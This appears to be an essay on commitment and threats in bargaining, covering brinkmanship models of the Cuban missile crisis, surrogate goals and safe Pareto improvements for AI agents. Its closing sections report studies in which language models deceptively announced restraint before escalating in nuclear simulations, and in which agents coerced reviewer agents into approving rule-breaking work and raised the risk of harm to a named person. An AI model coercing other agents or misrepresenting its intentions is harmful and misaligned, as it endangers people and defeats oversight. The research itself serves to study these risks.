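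The incentives change if a clash is worse than losing the resource. If a clash also lowers each AI's payoff by a further 100, two racing AIs average only about 31 each, less than the 40 either could get by letting the other commit. The two are then playing chicken again, because an AI should hold back if it is sure the other will race, but race if it expects the other to hold back.

An "updateless" agent follows whatever policy would have looked best before it received its current information. If others know this, it doesn't have to bind itself early, because it can later do what it would have wanted to commit to. DiGiovanni accepts that being updateless could prevent careless commitments, such as one by an agent that hadn't thought of a compromise. But an updateless agent will also ignore the other side's demand whenever responding to it would weaken its own bargaining position. When two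 such agents meet, neither responds to the other, so they are back in simultaneous chicken.

### Whether graded refusal makes committing pointless

Supporters of graded refusal think it is better to respond to a driver who has already committed to daring by swerving often, but not often enough to make committing worth more than a fair outcome. They can treat the coin toss, worth 2 to each driver, as the fair outcome. A committed driver gets 5 if the other swerves and loses 100 otherwise, so committing is worth less than the coin toss if the other swerves less than 102/105 of the time, or about 97.1%. If the other driver swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver averages 1.85, which is less than the coin toss would have given.

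Against an opponent committed to daring, a driver who swerves 97% of the time loses 3.97 on average, one who always refuses loses 100, and one who always swerves loses 1. Suppose a share u of opponents commit to daring whatever the driver's policy is, and the rest know the policy and choose what is best for them. Opponents in the second group toss the coin with a driver who refuses often enough, but dare against one who always swerves. Swerving 97% of the time then does better than always swerving if u is below about 50%, while always refusing does so only if u is below about 3%.

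On this view, it doesn't matter when the other side committed or whether it could have responded to the policy. Swerving more readily for opponents who committed early would reward early commitment, just as giving in too often to a robot programmed to demand $9 would reward building such robots. A sensible opponent who understands the policy has nothing to gain by committing, and one who commits anyway usually gets what it wants without a crash.

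DiGiovanni replies that this solves the problem only if the other side chooses its policy in response to yours, or if nearly everyone follows the same rule. Someone who commits before learning your policy may have good reason to expect you to swerve, so the commitment may be optimal given what they know at the time, even if it turns out badly.

The policy's narrow margin makes this objection stronger. Suppose an opponent is unsure whether you follow a graded policy or always swerve. With the 97% policy, it needs to be at least 95% sure that you follow the policy, or it will commit. Refusing more often deters opponents who have greater doubts, but makes each failure of deterrence more expensive:

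| Your response to a committed driver | Your average loss against one | How sure an opponent must be of your policy to be deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve 97% of the time | 3.97 | 95% |
| Swerve 90% of the time | 10.90 | 29% |
| Never swerve | 100 | 3% |

Unconditional refusal is therefore the most effective policy against opponents who doubt that you will refuse but still take the possibility into account, but by far the worst against opponents who have committed without considering your policy.

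An opponent might have a reason to ignore your policy when choosing its own. As DiGiovanni points out, you don't choose your policy in response to your opponent's, because you don't want to be exploited, and the opponent can reason the same way. It may expect most of those it meets to give in to a fixed demand, and so make one. If you have done the same, neither of you can swerve, and a crash is certain. Graded refusal keeps the chance of a crash at 3% only because the driver who uses it has not also made a fixed demand before seeing the other's choice.

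The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a party knows and believes when it commits. If it can verify your policy first, its best response is not to commit against you. If it has to commit before it can verify your policy, its decision depends on how many of the others it expects to give in. Supporters of graded refusal expect capable agents to predict one another well enough to avoid committing against someone who won't give in. DiGiovanni sees no good reason to be so confident. Two agents can share a decision theory and still model a situation differently or rely on different evidence about each other. A bargaining method that worked well against one agent's past opponents may also work badly against another agent's opponents.

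DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and thinks aggressive demands will be less common than fair ones because more parties accept a fair demand. That would make the undeterred share small, but DiGiovanni gives no figure for it. Whether graded refusal loses less overall than always swerving depends on the size of that share. The 97% figure may also not be strict enough, depending on how well opponents can predict the policy.

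The two sides could also agree on a way to settle incompatible demands without a crash. One such procedure is Yudkowsky's rule without randomness, under which a side accepts less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its own fair share. But DiGiovanni describes an AI that refuses to take part because it expects the other side to back down. If the AI agreed to the procedure, the other side would have less to fear from incompatible demands and might demand more. The other side could promise not to, but to prove it had kept its promise, it would have to show what it would have demanded if the AI had not agreed.

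## Brinkmanship: threats that create a risk of disaster

A driver who locks the steering wheel makes a crash certain unless the other driver swerves. Governments can't easily do the same with nuclear weapons. If two states can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because doing so would be suicidal. Nuclear states still put pressure on each other, and Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, explains Schelling's account of how they can. A state can credibly take steps that might lead to disaster, even if it would never choose disaster outright. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and making such threats is called brinkmanship.

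Schelling imagined two climbers near the edge of a cliff, where a fall by one would endanger the other. If the edge is clearly marked and the ground is firm, neither can frighten the other by walking towards it, since nobody believes either would jump. If the ground is loose and the wind is strong, standing near the edge is enough to frighten the other, because either might slip.

The threatener has to let events get partly out of its control in advance. If it could decide later whether the disaster happens, it would call the disaster off, just as Alice would walk away from her button, and the target would know this. *Brinkmanship*, a chapter of Dixit and Skeath's textbook *Games of Strategy*, compares this to Russian roulette, where someone who would never fire a chamber they knew was loaded might still accept a one-in-six chance that it is.

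Chance can also shrink a threat that can't otherwise be made smaller. Suppose Alice can rig her button to work slightly more than 10% of the time, and she loses nothing by pressing it when it fails. Bob should still pay, but Alice now risks so little that he needs a much stronger reputation to deter her, as he would against a threatener who usually bluffs. However, each refusal is also much less likely to ruin him.

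### The Cuban missile crisis as a gamble

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded their removal, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on the thirteenth day of the crisis. The textbook chapter treats the United States as the threatener. The Soviet leadership is either soft, preferring withdrawal to war, or hard, preferring war to withdrawal. The payoffs are rough guesses:

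| Outcome | United States | Soft Soviet leadership | Hard Soviet leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat, and the missiles stay | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Threat, and the Soviets withdraw | 1 | −4 | −8 |
| Threat, defiance and war | −10 | −8 | −4 |

The United States doesn't know which kind it faces. Let p be the probability that the leadership is hard. Suppose first that defiance makes war certain. A soft leadership withdraws and a hard one defies, so the threat is worth (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p, to the United States. This is better than −2 only if p is below 3/11, or about 0.27. The formula for the break-even refusal rate gives the same number, since the United States gains 3 if the threat works (G) and loses 8 if it leads to war (K).

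Now suppose that defiance leads to war only with probability q, and that otherwise the United States gives up and accepts the missiles. A soft leadership expects

−8q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 10q

from defiance, and gets −4 by withdrawing. It therefore withdraws only if

q > 0.6.

The chapter calls this the effectiveness condition. A hard leadership expects 2 − 6q from defiance, which is better than −8 for any q, so it always defies.

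For the United States, the threat is now worth

p(−2 − 8q) + (1 − p) = 1 − 3p − 8pq,

which is better than −2 only if

q < 0.375(1 − p)/p.

This is the acceptability condition. The likelier the Soviets are to be hard, the less risk the United States can accept:

| Probability that the Soviets are hard (p) | Highest acceptable risk of war (q) | Threats that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | Any above 0.6, including certain war |
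| 0.33 | 0.75 | Between 0.6 and 0.75 |
| 0.38 | 0.61 | Only just above 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | None |

Both conditions can hold only if p is below about 0.38. In the report's usual notation, the effectiveness condition is q > D/H, which is when Bob should pay. A threatener that follows through with probability q breaks even at a refusal rate of G/(G + qK), and the limit on p is this rate at the smallest q that makes the threat effective.

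Kennedy thought the chance that the blockade would lead to war was between one in three and even. The chapter uses this range as an estimate of p, which would leave it unclear whether the threat was worth making. But if defiance carries only a 60% risk of war, the overall chance of war is 0.6p. A one-in-three chance of war would then mean that p was about 0.56, too high for any acceptable threat to work. The limit on p also depends on the payoffs. It falls from 0.38 to one third in one of the chapter's exercises, which rates war at −12 for the United States instead of −10.

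Since Kennedy didn't know p and couldn't control q precisely, the chapter recommends starting with a small risk and raising it gradually. Eventually the target gives in, the risk becomes too great for the threatener, or the disaster happens.

### What a reputation for defiance does for the target

In this example, a reputation for defiance stops the threat only if p is above about 0.38. Below that, the United States makes the threat, and a target that always refuses meets disaster at least 60% of the time.

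A stronger reputation can also make war more likely. Soft leaderships withdraw, so if the United States uses the smallest risk that works, the overall chance of war is about 6% when p is 0.1 and 18% when p is 0.3. The chance rises to about 23% just below the limit, then drops to zero because the United States stops making threats. If it could only threaten war with certainty, it would stop at a p of 0.27. Being able to reduce the risk lets it threaten targets that would otherwise have been safe.

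Refusal looks better when judged by total loss. Compared with never having received the threat, a soft leadership loses 6 by withdrawing and slightly more than 6 on average by defying a 60% risk. These losses are close because a threatener that uses the smallest effective risk always leaves the target with about the same expected loss either way. Always refusing therefore has a lower total loss than always conceding if it prevents even a few threats. If refusal led to certain war, it would have to prevent more than 40% of threats. Always conceding still results in less executed harm, as long as the threatener can keep the risk from materialising after a concession.

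The 60% figure depends on scoring nuclear war as only 10 points worse for the Soviets than having the missiles in place, when withdrawal is already 6 points worse, so it shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the danger in a real crisis. If war is −100 for both sides and hard leaderships still always defy, the smallest effective risk falls to about 6%, while the limit on p falls only slightly, to 0.34. The score for war therefore affects the risk a refuser runs more than it affects the reputation needed to stop the threat.

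### When both sides hold out

Khrushchev could also wait for Kennedy to give in. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the crisis as a game of chicken that lasts up to 13 days. Each day, either side can concede. A side gains 1 by winning, loses 1 by conceding alone and loses C in a disaster. Each side knows only its own C, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10. A side with C below 1 never concedes. If neither side concedes, the probability of disaster is 1% on the first day, around 20% in the middle of the crisis and 100% on the last day, when American invasion plans would have gone into effect.

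Sides that fear disaster most give in first, so each day without a concession leaves tougher opponents. By the last two days, only sides with C below 1.8 remain. Dixit and colleagues estimate the cumulative probability of disaster at about 60%, but stress that their inputs are guesses.

The daily risk came largely from people whom the leaders didn't fully control. A Soviet commander in Cuba shot down an American spy plane after reading his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. Dixit and colleagues retell an account in which American aircraft dropped flares near a surfaced Soviet submarine, and its captain, thinking he was under attack, ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. A signalman with a searchlight was stuck in the hatch, which kept another officer outside long enough to see the Americans signal an apology.

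Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, put the chance of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, not knowing how far the leaders had lost control. A target deciding to refuse a threat could underestimate the risk for the same reason.

The 60% is best understood as the risk in a crisis that nobody ends early. Most crises in the model would end sooner. To see this, suppose the risk builds up smoothly instead of day by day. By holding out a moment longer, a side risks losing C instead of 1, but it gains 2 if the other side gives in at that moment. Balancing the two, a side with cost C gives in when the accumulated risk reaches

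1 − [(C − 1)/(0.9C)]².

This is about 2% if C is 9, 21% if C is 5 and 69% if C is 2. Averaged over all possible pairs of opponents, about 17% of crises end in disaster.

The same calculation can compare policies for a target that would lose five times as much from disaster as from conceding:

| Target's policy | Chance of disaster | Target's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Concede immediately | 0 | −1 |
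| Hold out until the risk reaches 21% | 15% | −0.67 |
| Never concede, but the other side doesn't know | 35% | −1.08 |
| Never concede, and the other side knows | 10% | +0.40 |

If the other side knows that the target will never concede, it gives in immediately, unless it is one of the 10% that never concede either. If it doesn't know, it holds out, hoping the target will give in. The chance of disaster is then more than three times as high, and unconditional refusal is slightly worse for this target than conceding immediately.

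### Whether greater resolve makes disaster more likely

Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of disaster it would accept in order to prevail. If prevailing is worth w, submitting costs s and disaster costs d, resolve is

R = (w + s)/(w + d).

This is Ellsberg's critical risk, where holding out is the gamble and submitting is the safe option. For the target in the last table, the critical risk is 2/6, or 33%.

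Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which the states bid risk instead of money. The state willing to run more risk prevails, but both states run the level of risk at which the loser quits. If everyone knows which state is more resolute, the less resolute state has no reason to bid, because it would run a risk and lose anyway. Crises therefore happen only when it is uncertain which state is more resolute.

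A more resolute state holds out longer, which makes a crisis more dangerous, but its opponent gives in sooner if it believes the state is more resolute. As a state's reputation for toughness improves from a low level, the danger first rises, because the opponent becomes less sure which of them is tougher, and later falls as this becomes clear. The risks can be quite small. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less, and a state whose own resolve is 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%.

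Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, models a crisis as a sequence of bargaining moves and finds that the more resolute state may lose. Greater resolve can even lower a state's chance of prevailing and its expected payoff. Correcting a misperception can also make a crisis less stable. The later auction model suggests one way this could happen: a state that overestimates its opponent stays out of a crisis, but enters one when it learns that the two are evenly matched.

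Slowing a crisis down may not make it safer. Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, shows that the total risk the two sides run doesn't depend on how quickly the danger grows, because they quit sooner when it grows faster. The smooth version of the Cuban game has the same property. But this assumes that both sides know the risk, and in a slower crisis they would have more time to discover a mistake like Ellsberg's.

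Defences against a threatened harm can make that harm more likely. Powell argues that unless a national missile defence is extremely effective, it will probably increase the risk that nuclear weapons hit the United States. The defence reduces the expected harm from a disaster, so the United States pushes harder in a crisis, which makes the crisis more likely to get out of control. Similarly, a firm that expects its backups to limit the damage might refuse more ransom demands and so be harmed by more attacks, though each would hurt it less.

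Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, adds a trade-off between military power and the risk of escalation. In this model, a challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. A reputation for refusing threats could therefore lead challengers to use less force, as well as to make fewer challenges.

### The objection from perfect deterrence theory

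Zagare objects that theories in Schelling's tradition can explain why peace lasted during the Cold War only by assuming that each side was both rational enough to fear war and irrational enough to start one if challenged. These theories treat a nuclear confrontation as a game of chicken, in which each side does better to dare if it expects the other to hold back, so peace between them shouldn't last.

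Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Perfect Deterrence*, build their alternative on threats that a player would want to carry out when the time came. They let preferences vary, so some players would rather fight than lose. In their theory, a defender can deter a challenge without being willing to fight. If neither side would fight and the challenger would back down when resisted, the defender can safely resist, and the challenger makes no demand because it would only be humiliated. Bob is in the defender's position when he knows that Alice hasn't bound herself to press the button.

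The objection is strongest against threats to start a nuclear war deliberately. In brinkmanship nobody has to make that choice, and in Powell's auction each state holds out only as long as it expects to benefit. These models assume the risk without explaining where it comes from. A leader who could easily reduce the risk would want to do so as it grew, and the other side would know this. Brinkmanship therefore depends on leaders really having limited control, as they seem to have had in 1962.

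Targets that promise to refuse face the same test. A hard Soviet leadership passes it because it would rather defy the threat whatever the risk. A soft one that has promised to defy would rather withdraw once the risk is above 60%. If the risk is only slightly above that, though, a small penalty for withdrawing would make it defy. A penalty of 1 point would force the United States to threaten a risk of at least 70%, and would lower the limit on p from 0.38 to 0.35. The United States would then have a workable threat in fewer cases, but refusing one would be more dangerous.

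### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Few real nuclear crises exist on which to test theories of brinkmanship. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

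On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action didn't have to match the announcement, and neither player could see the other's choice for that turn. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the players saw them only as verbal descriptions. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent that it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

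Players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Players reached all-out nuclear war in three cases, and Gemini chose it in one of them. The other two were accidents of the kind that Schelling's threats rely on. They followed extreme choices by GPT-5.2, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

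The players never chose any of the eight available actions that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action they chose was returning to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne counted 268 nuclear moves, including threats, for which the opponent's next action was observable. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of them, and after only 18% of those at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. De-escalating meant using less violence, not giving up a demand. The 25% figure alone doesn't show whether the threats had any effect, because opponents might have de-escalated just as often after other moves.

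GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it in games without a deadline. Its opponents believed it and escalated, and it lost all of those games against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won 75%, sometimes against opponents that still expected restraint. Two copies of Claude, which mostly found each other's statements credible, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh. Payne takes this as evidence that credibility can speed up a conflict. It also fits Powell's model, in which the danger arises when two sides are closely matched.

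Twenty-one games are a small sample, and the setup may have encouraged stubbornness. The simulation had winners and losers, one of the two leaders was described to the players as tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios a player that backed down would have lost its allies. But language models may also be more aggressive than people in such crises. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

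In effect, the players in Payne's games were not deterred from making threats, and their targets never gave in. More threats are carried out under this combination than under any other.

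## Surrogate goals: making a refused threat less harmful

In most of the models so far, a threatener who carries out a threat does the full harm, H. Surrogate goals are meant to reduce that harm without changing how either side bargains. The target adds a goal whose loss does no real damage, and responds to threats against that goal exactly as it would to threats of real harm.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines someone who fears death threats and decides to care strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead. Such spheres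 almost never occur otherwise, so the new goal doesn't interfere with ordinary life. People can't easily change what they care about, so the idea is better suited to AI agents that act for them.

Oesterheld and colleagues use a simpler surrogate, burning money. Suppose Bob hands his affairs to an AI agent that treats Alice burning $500 of her own money as just as bad as her pressing the button that destroys $10,000 of his. Either act costs her $500, so G, K and her break-even refusal rate stay the same. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing. Alice also needs a slight reason to threaten to burn money rather than to press the button. Burning could cost her slightly less, or the agent could give in slightly less often to threats to press the button.

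### How much harm it avoids

The table uses the invented population from the one-shot game, with u = 0.2 and Bob's usual payoffs. A threat is "deflected" if the threatener aims it at the surrogate goal.

| Refusal rate | Executed threats per potential threatener | Bob's average loss with no surrogate goal | If three quarters of threats are deflected | If all are deflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.092 | $1,748 | $1,058 | $828 |
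| 0.25 | 0.200 | $2,600 | $1,100 | $600 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | $3,300 | $1,050 | $300 |
| 1 | 0.200 | $2,000 | $500 | $0 |

The number of executed threats is the same in every column, but fewer of them hurt Bob. If three quarters are deflected, always refusing has a lower total loss than always paying when u is below 40%, compared with below 10% when none are deflected.

These figures assume that every threatener is equally willing to switch, which is optimistic. Someone who wants to do the harm for its own sake won't accept a substitute. Someone who threatens because they haven't heard of Bob's refusal policy probably hasn't heard of his surrogate goal either. If none of the undeterred threateners switch and all the others do, full refusal still costs Bob $2,000, because only the undeterred threaten him. Refusing half the time now costs $1,300 instead of $3,300. So a surrogate goal may help a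 target least if it always refuses, and it can turn a move from half to full refusal from an improvement into a mistake.

### Getting threateners to accept the substitute

Alice has to believe that Bob's agent really cares about burnt money. Baumann points out that an agent that has adopted a surrogate goal has a reason to keep it secret, since anyone who learns of it can use it for threats. It is easier to announce the change beforehand. Sincerity is also hard to prove, according to Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, because people usually infer an agent's values from its behavior, and a surrogate goal should not change that behavior in ordinary situations. An agent could spend some resources on the goal to prove its sincerity, but this wastes some of what the goal was supposed to protect. AI systems whose goals others can inspect might avoid this problem.

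The threatener could also threaten both goals at once. Baumann suggests a surrogate harm that can grow without limit, such as a sphere of any size, so that someone who wants a more frightening threat can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. Yudkowsky objects that the modified agent would have reason to delete the surrogate goal or protect it with another one. Baumann thinks the agent could commit to keeping its new values.

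A harder requirement is that threats against the surrogate be about as attractive to make as threats against the original goal. If they are much more attractive, the target will receive more threats. If they are less attractive, threateners may punish the target for adopting the surrogate, and they would do so by harming what the target originally cared about.

The target can't easily meet this requirement if it doesn't know the threatener's costs. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who knows what each act would cost and threatens whichever is cheaper to carry out. Suppose Alice's costs for pressing the button and for burning money vary independently around their averages, each with a standard deviation of $100. Baumann's formulas then give the following results, where the last column is Bob's loss from his weaker bargaining position if the threat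 is fully credible:

| How much cheaper the surrogate is for Alice on average | Share of threats deflected | Bob's bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $28 |
| $100 | 76% | $60 |
| $200 | 92% | $103 |
| $300 | 98% | $150 |

Bob can't both deflect a high share of threats and keep his bargaining loss negligible. With $10,000 at stake, he should accept the loss. If Alice carries out 30% of her threats, making the surrogate threat $200 cheaper for her to carry out than the original avoids about $1,260 more harm than making the two equally costly, and adds only about $75 to the bargaining loss. But the model takes the number of threats as given, and a cheaper surrogate can encourage more of them. Lowering Alice's cost, K, from $500 to $300 raises her break-even refusal rate from 0.67 to 0.77, so a target that refuses 70% of the time would deter her from threatening to press the button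 but not from threatening to burn money.

### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalises the idea to any game that people play through representatives. A new set of instructions to the representatives is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every player at least as well off as the original instructions would have, no matter how the representatives would have played. Because of this guarantee, nobody has to estimate how likely conflict is.

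In the paper's main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. A commission can send the army to demand the desert, or give up the desert and keep the army at home for defence. If both send armies, there is a devastating war. The countries can instead tell their commissions to do without armies, send only a leader to make any demand, and treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were a war. They could pay the commissions in a way that rewards following these instructions. Each country's instructions apply only if the other country gives the same ones, because a country with an army could invade a country without one.

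Suppose each commission would have demanded the desert 40% of the time. Both would then have demanded it in 16% of cases, and war would have followed. Under the new instructions, both still demand it in 16% of cases, but there is no war.

The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they make the same choices in two games that differ only in their labels or the scale of their payoffs. Both assumptions seem reasonable for a single game. But the countries might appoint different commissions, or give them different advice, if they knew that a clash would be harmless.

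### The caravan and the bandits

CLR lists a set of objections that Vojta Kovařík formalised in 2021, and the main one concerns this last point. In Kovařík's example, a caravan carries goods worth $10 past a group of bandits. The caravan and the bandits each need $1 of food, though bandits who leave the caravan alone can forage for theirs. If the caravan gives in to armed bandits, $2 of goods gets trampled and the two sides split the rest. If it resists, the goods are destroyed and both sides suffer injuries. The bandits could also make an unarmed demand, which the caravan can agree to treat as if it were armed. The payoffs work out as follows, with the caravan's first:

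| Caravan's choice | Bandits leave it alone | Armed demand | Unarmed demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give in | 9, 0 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | 9, 0 | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Without unarmed demands, there is an equilibrium in which the bandits attack and the caravan gives in, and there are others in which the caravan resists at least 60% of the time and the bandits stay away. The bandits gain 3 if the caravan gives in and lose 2 if it resists, so 60% is the break-even refusal rate. Kovařík takes the first equilibrium as the default, because in the others the bandits never rob anyone and so have little reason to be bandits.

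If the caravan gives in to both kinds of demand, unarmed demands leave each side with 4 instead of 3. But the merchant who sends the caravan can take the new arrangement into account when telling it whether to give in or resist. Suppose the bandits always make some demand. Unarmed demands are better for them whatever the merchant's instructions, since they get 4 rather than 3 if the caravan gives in and −1 rather than −2 if it resists. A merchant who expects unarmed demands gets 9 if the caravan resists and 4 if it gives in. In the only equilibrium of this larger game, the bandits make unarmed demands and the caravan always resists. The bandits end up with −1 and would have done better to leave the caravan alone.

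This is the best possible result for the merchant, but the bandits may anticipate it. If they can visibly commit to real weapons before the merchant gives any instructions, the caravan does best to give in, and the bandits get 3. The danger is that both sides commit without seeing what the other has done, as in a commitment race. The merchant orders the caravan to resist, expecting unarmed bandits, while the bandits bring real weapons, expecting the caravan to give in. The surrogate then leads to the violence it was supposed to prevent, and both sides get −2.

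The shift towards resistance can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose a fraction e of bandits still carry weapons and each caravan responds in the same way to all demands. A caravan that always resists averages 9(1 − e) − 2e, while one that always gives in averages 4(1 − e) + 3e. Resisting is better once more than half the bandits are unarmed. Merchants whose caravans happen to resist then earn more, and others copy them or go out of business.

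### Whether the target can keep its old refusal rate

Oesterheld replied that supporters already knew that surrogate goals depend on unchanged behaviour, and that this isn't so hard to arrange. Two parties could each send a lawyer to negotiate, with contracts that pay the lawyers according to the modified game. The caravan's lawyer would then lose as much pay over an unarmed attack as over a real one. The merchant could beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would have a financial reason to ignore this. A merchant could still hire a more aggressive lawyer, though it may be hard to tell which lawyers are aggressive, and many people would use the one they already have. An agent that changes its own goals has less of this problem, because the changed goals guide all its later decisions.

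Others pointed out that the caravan doesn't need the bandits' agreement. It can announce that it will respond to unarmed demands as it does to armed ones. If the bandits ignore this and bring real weapons, the caravan is no worse off than before. But a promise to treat both kinds of demand alike lets the caravan resist both more often. The bandits should accept only the stronger promise that the caravan will resist as often as it would if unarmed demands didn't exist. In the default equilibrium, the bandits get 3 from armed demands. Unarmed demands are worth 4 − 5r to them, where r is the probability that the caravan resists, so they lose by switching if the caravan resists more than 20% of the time.

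Kovařík accepted that the stronger promise would work, but didn't see how people could make it. Once unarmed demands are common, it may be unclear how anyone would have behaved without them. Merchants who keep the promise may also lose business to those who don't, unless they can build a reputation for keeping it. Kovařík thought the promise would be more realistic for a powerful AI system that faced no such competition. That seems right, and it means the case for surrogate goals is strongest where others can check both what an agent cares about and how it decides whether to refuse.

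### When each side would agree to take part

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) asks when agents who do have beliefs about each other would want an arrangement like this. In its model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. In one example, two AI assistants choose a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second slot is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get nothing. This may happen because each insists on its favourite slot, expecting the other to yield.

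A renegotiating program adds a step to whatever its owner would otherwise have submitted:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates.
2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would have done against each other.
3. It looks for an outcome that is at least as good for both sides.
4. If both programs propose the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise each acts as its original program would have.

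The assistants could use this to replace every clash with a meeting in the third slot, so that each gets 1 instead of nothing.

A player might refuse to renegotiate to keep its bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will prefer some renegotiating program if it favours renegotiation when its expected payoff is the same either way and is certain that others won't punish renegotiation. The second condition means that when two programs fail to renegotiate, each responds to the other as it would have responded to the original program. A threatener that made harsher demands of anyone willing to renegotiate would break this condition.

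Under similar assumptions, each player will also be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where both sides get their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In the scheduling example, this point gives each player 1, the same as the third slot. A player doesn't risk a worse deal by being willing to go that far, because no efficient outcome would have given it less. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that this guarantee can't be strengthened in general.

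The same idea can go wrong when applied to threats. Suppose Bob refuses to pay, and he and Alice agree that he will throw away $1,000 instead of her pressing the button. He saves $9,000 and she saves $500. But a refused threat now costs her nothing, so her break-even refusal rate rises from 2/3 to 1, and Bob can no longer deter her by refusing 70% of the time. The proofs take each player's beliefs as given, so they don't rule out that Alice will threaten more often once she expects Bob to renegotiate. If she had to burn $500 after a refusal, she would lose as much from a refused threat as before.

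### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They built 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person or business. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would have cost. In a third version, it threatens to do something pointless, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

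They compared four methods. The first and simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, so that the model answered threats to burn money as it had answered ordinary threats. The third split the task into separate prompts. The model checked for a surrogate threat, rewrote any it found as an ordinary threat, and answered the rewrite in a fresh context that didn't mention surrogate goals. The fourth was the same as the third, but used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

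The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all much less capable than the models of 2026. For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 answers to estimate how often a model gave in. They compared its response to the surrogate threat with its original response to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning, which they tried only on GPT-3.5, gave the closest match, followed closely by the three-step method. The simple prompt did much worse. With fine-tuning or the three-step method, the models' responses to ordinary threats didn't measurably change. But GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, and produced usable three-step results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

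Oesterheld and colleagues also tested for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, such as a bush fire or an art installation. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 points for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by slightly over 5 points when models reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when they did not. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, mainly because the model refused more questions, but had no such effect on GPT-4. Overall, the researchers favour the three-step method.

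The three-step method also partly answers Kovařík's objection. If the model rewrites the threat correctly, the prompt that decides whether to give in contains no sign that the threat is harmless, so the model can't refuse more often for that reason. The owner could still choose a model that gives in less often. In preliminary tests, some models were inclined never to give in to threats, which makes a perfect match trivial, so the researchers changed the prompts to get more varied behaviour. The experiment also had no threatener deciding which threat to make, so it shows that a target can respond consistently, but not that threateners would believe it or switch to burning money.

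### Coercion between AI agents

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied newer models both making and receiving threats. In three of their settings, one agent asked another to approve something that broke the rules: a plan that violated data-protection law, code with a security flaw, or a research report that departed from its registered method. In some runs, the researchers told the first agent to use coercion. It had tools for penalizing the reviewer, such as filing a complaint about its performance, and for raising the risk of harm to a named person.

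In these settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run, and used a tool that put the named person at greater risk in 64–91% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 made threats in only 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4 of 2,240, including runs in a fourth setting, a negotiation over meeting times.

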